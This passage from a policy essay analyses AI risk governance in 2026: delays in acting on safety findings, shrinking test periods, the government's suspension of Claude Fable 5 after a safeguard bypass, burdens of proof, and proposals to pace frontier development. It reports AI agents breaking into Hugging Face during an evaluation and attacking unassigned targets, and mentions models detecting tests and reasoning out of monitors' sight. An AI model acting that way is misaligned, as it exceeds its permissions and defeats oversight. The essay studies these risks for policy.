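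The choice of equations can matter more than any of these inputs. In Gan's main scenario, stronger models make capability research ten times as productive but don't make safety research more productive. Safety research also gains nothing from growth in computing power if its share of that power stays the same. When Gan lets safety research benefit from this growth, a hazard ceiling that delays development by a year cuts the risk by 74 percentage points instead of 11.

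EleutherAI's model assumes that detection and repair keep pace with the growth of AI labor, so fast and slow development lead to the same uncooperative share. That assumption is also doubtful. EleutherAI estimated the rate of fixing from Anthropic's reports, in which scores for known misbehavior fell halfway to their minimum about every 4 months, while AI labor doubled about every 5 months. If fixes took the same number of months however fast AI labor grew, slowing that growth to one-sixth of its rate would have the same effect as fixing problems six times as fast, which is enough to keep the share below 10 percent.

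Developers could test which assumption is closer to the truth by recording how long they take to fix each kind of misbehavior as AI does more of the work. Slowing down would add little protection against known failures if this time shrinks as fast as AI labor grows, but a lot if it stays the same.

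## Delays in acting on evidence and proposals to change the pace

Fixing a known fault takes up only part of the delay between discovering a danger and reducing it. Someone first has to notice and understand the finding. Once a fix exists, the company has to decide whether to delay a release to include it, and if companies won't act by themselves, a government may have to pass a law.

### What a delay costs

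Suppose every finding takes D months to become protection, and new knowledge halves the hazard every T months. Today's protection then reflects what researchers knew D months ago, so the hazard is higher than it would be without the delay by a factor of

2^(D/T)

In the favorable example from the beginning, T is 4 months, so an 8-month delay makes the hazard four times as high at every date. The hazard still halves every year, but if it starts at 4 percent a month instead of 1 percent, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens rises from 16 to 50 percent.

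A delay of the same length raises the hazard more when AI development speeds up. If the pace of both capability and safety research doubled, knowledge would halve the hazard every 2 months, and an 8-month delay would make the hazard 16 times as high as it would be without the delay. Companies and governments would have to act faster to keep delays from raising the hazard by a larger factor than before.

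Actual delays range from minutes to years. The last column of the table shows how much higher the hazard would be if every finding took that long to act on and T were 4 months. The last row concerns the SAFE AI Act, a draft US bill described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

| What had to happen | Time | Effect on the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| A person at OpenAI starts reviewing an alert after a model in training reaches the internet | 18 minutes | negligible |
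| Anthropic fixes a bypass of Claude Fable 5's safeguards and the US government lifts its restrictions | 18 days | 11% higher |
| OpenAI finds that its agents broke into Hugging Face, after a team saw warning signs in May | about 2 months | 41% higher |
| Anthropic finds a January incident in its own transcripts | about 7 months | 3.4 times as high |
| Most measures in the SAFE AI Act take effect after it passes | 18 months | 23 times as high |

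These are single cases, and some cover only part of the process, such as the time until a review starts, when nothing has been fixed yet. A law's delay doesn't apply to every finding, because the law can require companies to act on later findings.

### Shorter test periods

Outside testers often have the last chance to influence a release, and they are getting less time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, reports that some testers had days instead of weeks to study a model. They often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. If a team gives a model 300 opportunities for misconduct a day and sees none in three weeks, the rule of three puts the misconduct rate below one in 2,100 with 95% confidence. After three days without misconduct, the team can only put the rate below one in 300.

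Good tests are also becoming expensive. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, received a request for a harder cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks testers get short periods and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with the companies they assess. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that testing just before public release is too late, because a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal testing. The Hugging Face break-in supports his argument, since it happened during an evaluation.

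### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a similar problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

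Safety assessments can lag behind AI development. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues published an assessment, with contributions from more than 100 experts, that covered evidence published before December 2025. They judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. By July, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. This was far short of a permanent loss of control, but much closer to one than anything in the evidence from 2025.

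Waiting may not resolve the dilemma either, since a government could still lack conclusive evidence years later. Bengio and colleagues note that companies have reasons to withhold important information and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious risks but couldn't predict their exact form. The company feared that early rules would impose pointless requirements and miss the real dangers. It therefore backed laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures, tests and critical incidents, and hoped that this evidence would help lawmakers write more precise rules later.

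By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough to justify binding rules and that policy was at least a year behind. The approach was reasonable, but it took about three years to reach that point. Over the same period, AI models' time horizons on METR's tests grew from 4 minutes to at least 16 hours.

### The withdrawal of two Claude models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Three days later, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using either one, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

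Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future models. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful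 AI models* that the Commerce Department kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. It argued that holding every developer to this standard would essentially stop new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* likewise criticizes the directive as arbitrary and made after the fact.

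A bypass that gives people only what weaker models already offer is little evidence that a new model adds danger, although it reveals a weakness that someone might exploit further. Judging by the public facts, the government reacted too strongly. But most of those facts come from Anthropic, which had a large commercial interest in the outcome.

Much stronger evidence was acted on more slowly that summer. When the government issued its order, a team at OpenAI had already seen the first warning signs of the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic's transcripts contained a record of the January incident that nobody had found. The government could act quickly on a report that happened to reach it, but had no reliable way to get more important evidence from inside the companies.

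Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. It would rate a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily people could find it. The Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. With an agreed scale, companies and officials could spend less time arguing about what a finding means.

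The government has not published its own criteria. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at first. Altman said he had no objection to extensive testing but disliked having the government choose his customers.

An executive order from June calls for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models. Just Security argues that courts would stop any attempt to make the framework mandatory without a basis in statute. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it private. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

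### Who has to prove what

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about whether critics must show that a model is dangerous before its developer holds it back, or the developer must show that it is safe before releasing it.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of putting the burden of proof on its critics. In a 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI had attributed its caution over GPT-2 to a belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Brundage said this belief had played no part. He saw the release as an early example of iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one. He feared that the new account would make concerns look alarmist and that people would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent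 dangers" to act on them.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a government that demands strong evidence before it regulates will systematically neglect some risks, such as those that are hard to measure or have no precedent. Defenders of the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues want governments to start with rules that help people find and study risks, and list 15 goals for such rules, including incident reporting and independent risk assessment.

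Bommasani and colleagues, in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), give scientific evidence a more central place in deciding what to regulate. But they also want policy to produce evidence, for example through testing before release, disclosure by developers and protection for independent researchers. The two papers therefore largely agree on what governments should do first. Neither paper settles how far a government should go to address a severe risk while the evidence is still weak.

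The right standard of proof depends on the stakes. A precaution is worth taking if

probability of the danger > cost of the precaution / (chance that it works × harm it would prevent)

If the harm is 50 times the cost of the precaution and the precaution is certain to work, a 2 percent probability of danger is enough to justify it. If the precaution has a one in four chance of working, the threshold rises to 8 percent. In either case, waiting until the danger is more likely than not would be a serious mistake. The formula also supports Bommasani and colleagues' emphasis on science, because evidence about whether a measure works matters as much as evidence about the danger. Measures that are easy to reverse need less evidence of both kinds.

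### Ways to learn faster

Governments could require companies to report serious incidents. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reporting has not been enough and that the government also needs the power to investigate and more information about how companies use models internally. The incidents of 2026 support this, since Anthropic searched its transcripts only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI had been required to report the warning signs it saw in May, Anthropic might have started its search two months earlier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, also recommends that policymakers set up reporting by frontier developers.

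Outsiders could also examine the evidence directly. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei promised in September to give independent evaluators a desk, a badge, company computers and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. They could talk to employees and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings just because they were unfavorable. Amodei compares the evaluators to government supervisors who work inside banks. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reports that Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

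Such evaluators could check forecasts and safety claims against private records, which outsiders have been unable to do. But redaction may still keep important evidence from the public, as it did when METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The companies also made these promises voluntarily and could withdraw them.

Developers can also gather evidence with little effort by repeating old audits on new models and running new audits on old ones. Suppose an old audit found misconduct in 4 percent of an old model's runs and finds it in 1 percent of a new model's, an apparent fall of three quarters. A newer audit then finds it in 12 percent of the old model's runs and 9 percent of the new model's, a fall of only one quarter. The old audit detected a third of the old model's known misconduct but only a ninth of the new model's. Developers would learn that misconduct had fallen less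 than it seemed and that the old audit was quickly becoming less effective.

The numbers are invented. To make the comparison, auditors would have to use the same grading standards throughout, and developers would have to keep old models available, as EleutherAI recommends. Even then, the comparison would leave out any misconduct that both audits miss.

More computing power would speed up safety research as well as testing. In Gan's simulation, a larger share for safety research cut the risk of catastrophe without delaying any capability. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic promised the government a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research but did not say how much. Such promises need checking. According to Nolan, about half a dozen people told Fortune in 2024 that OpenAI had never given the promised 20 percent of computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on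 the long-term risks of superintelligence.

### Ways to slow the danger

In June 2026, Amodei proposed rules for AI modeled on those for aviation. Independent testers would assess the most powerful models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He thought stricter measures might become necessary but warned against adopting them too early. The proposed rules would affect which models reach the public but would not directly limit how fast developers improve their models.

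Three months later, Amodei called for such a limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had given them. He estimated that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

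Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, which would require a US antitrust waiver. Finally, democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments, perhaps over a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He compares this to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and calls it just at the edge of what is possible. Infobae points out that Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who let others see what the company is doing but don't slow it down.

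Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to improve alignment. In Gan's main scenario, one year of safety research cuts all later hazard by a factor of about 2.8, and two years cut it by a factor of about 8. If the research is half as productive, the 2.8-fold reduction takes two years. So Amodei's claim is plausible but depends heavily on how productive the research is.

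Amodei (2026) sets out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, and argues that the size of the risk depends on people's choices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees that developers can make the risk much worse through mistakes but doubts that careful work and moderate caution will be enough. He also objects that Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier while setting a good example leads others to race toward superintelligence.

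In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a think tank, has since pointed out that "pacing" can mean many different policies. It recommends preparing now for the risks of automated AI research but warns that slowing AI would also delay its benefits.

OpenAI's November proposal, by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, is more specific. Developers would agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Developers would therefore bear the burden of proof, at least at the limits. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower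 values meaning better prediction. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely ones.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He added that a limit on perplexity would push developers toward more reinforcement learning.

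This last objection is especially important because Hobbhahn found more evaluation awareness in models that had received more reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity could therefore make tests less reliable. But OpenAI found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down, so the same limit might slow the growth of reasoning that monitors can't read. A combination of measures would be harder to game than perplexity alone.

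Members of the US Congress have proposed three major AI bills, none of which was law as of December 4, 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

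The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They do this by slowing research, demanding more transparency and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Each country regulates its own companies and can verify what the others are doing. The scenario's writers put the chance of something like this happening at 5 to 20 percent. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

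### The case for being able to slow down

Carlsmith thinks people should "build the brakes" even if they disagree about when to use them. He argues that safety work takes time, and that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only if developers slow down enough to do it. In his view, people who accept that such scenarios exist but reject all restraint effectively have no plan for surviving them.

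Carlsmith doesn't think developers should have to prove that AI is safe before they continue, because delay also does harm. He estimates that about 0.75 percent of people die each year and that dangers other than AI have a 0.1 percent chance each year of destroying civilization's future. Even if safe superintelligence would end both risks, he thinks another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, with the lower figure applying to someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival. He expects the first few years of a slowdown to meet this condition easily, though a slowdown of several decades might not.

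He also disputes the common view that rivals will always race. Suppose a country faces a 50 percent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does and 10 percent if both go slowly. If the rival races, the country does better by racing too. But if the rival goes slowly, racing raises the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points. If the country values its own dominance at 1 and extinction at 0, racing alone is worth 0.5, while both going slowly is worth 0.9 times the value of a shared world order. Going slowly is then better if the country values a shared order at more than about 0.56.

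Each country may be willing to hold back if it expects the other to, and assuming that the other will race can cause a race. This argument fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, because that government may race whatever the other does.

The ability to slow AI development may also disappear if nobody secures it early. *The Closing Window*, a paper about how governments could lose the power to restrain AI, identifies three likely causes: the spread of hardware, continued improvement in algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models.

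### Objections to slowing down

Rivals could catch up during a slowdown. Governments can monitor advanced chips fairly well, because a few companies make them with rare and expensive equipment, but better algorithms are much harder to detect. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halves about every 8 months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in about 27 months, and one with a hundredth in about 53. A pause might slow algorithmic progress by leaving fewer chips for experiments, but AI researchers might speed it up.

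Carlsmith therefore thinks that controls on computing power could provide at least a few more years, which he expects to be the most valuable ones for safety research, but he doubts that the controls could last for decades. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. It estimates that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that countries could declare, and it thinks that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the approved projects. But if the remaining 1 percent went to one secret project, algorithms kept improving at the current rate and the approved projects made no progress, the secret project would catch up in under four and a half years. A ten-year delay therefore requires slower algorithmic progress, better detection or continued progress by the approved projects.

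Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power. A national regulator can approve models without building any, just as the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft without making them, but there is no neutral regulator between rival countries. An inspector who examines an American company's safety evidence might pass its methods to China. Countries could avoid this problem by sharing everything in one joint project or by letting one country enforce the rules on the rest, but both arrangements would concentrate enormous power. Policing research on algorithms could also require very intrusive surveillance. But an unrestrained race can concentrate power too, and a slowdown would give countries time to strengthen their checks on power.

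A slowdown can also build up unused progress, or overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that a limit on training leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly and developers can largely catch up to where they would have been. Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every 6 months, but a rule keeps training runs at their present size for two years. If the rule then lapses, developers can immediately make their runs 16 times as large. What people learned about the old models during the delay would probably transfer poorly to the new ones. Regulators could reduce this danger by raising the limit in steps, but not if the limit depends on a treaty that collapses.

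Finally, slowing AI may reduce the evidence that comes from using it. This objection is strongest when a government keeps a finished model from all users, as it did with Fable 5. It is weaker when developers delay the next generation but keep existing models in use, because people continue to produce evidence about those models and researchers have longer to study each one before its successor arrives. Researchers still lose early evidence about stronger models. A small, monitored release can provide some of it, as OpenAI's trial of its long-running model did, but only if the model is safe enough to try.

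### Which measures depend on disputed assumptions

Incident reporting, outside access and repeated audits are useful whether AI turns out to be very dangerous or fairly safe, because good evidence can justify either more restraint or less. They cost little compared with a slowdown and don't require rivals to cooperate. But they reduce the hazard only if somebody acts on what they reveal, and they may reveal little about a model that hides its intentions well.

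More computing power for safety research also helps under most assumptions. How much it helps is disputed, because that depends on how productive the research is and how well the results transfer to stronger models.

A more serious drawback of the ability to slow down AI development is that a government could abuse it. But the ability is valuable even if no one knows today whether a slowdown will be necessary, and a narrow power with published criteria would be much harder to abuse than the one the US government used in June 2026.

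An actual slowdown depends on the most disputed assumptions:

| Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|
| Researchers learn enough in the extra time | People face the existing danger for longer and gain little protection |
| What they learn applies to stronger models | Most of the benefit disappears when development resumes |
| Rivals slow down too, or are far enough behind | A less careful developer may take the lead |
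| The limit rises gradually | Capability may jump by several generations at once |

A slowdown can still be worthwhile if some of these assumptions are only partly true, especially if the danger is growing as fast as Amodei fears. But Gan's model showed that no regulator can promise a slowdown will be both short and sufficient. An adaptive speed limit avoids a fixed date, but the regulator needs timely evidence from inside the companies, which the US government did not have in June 2026.
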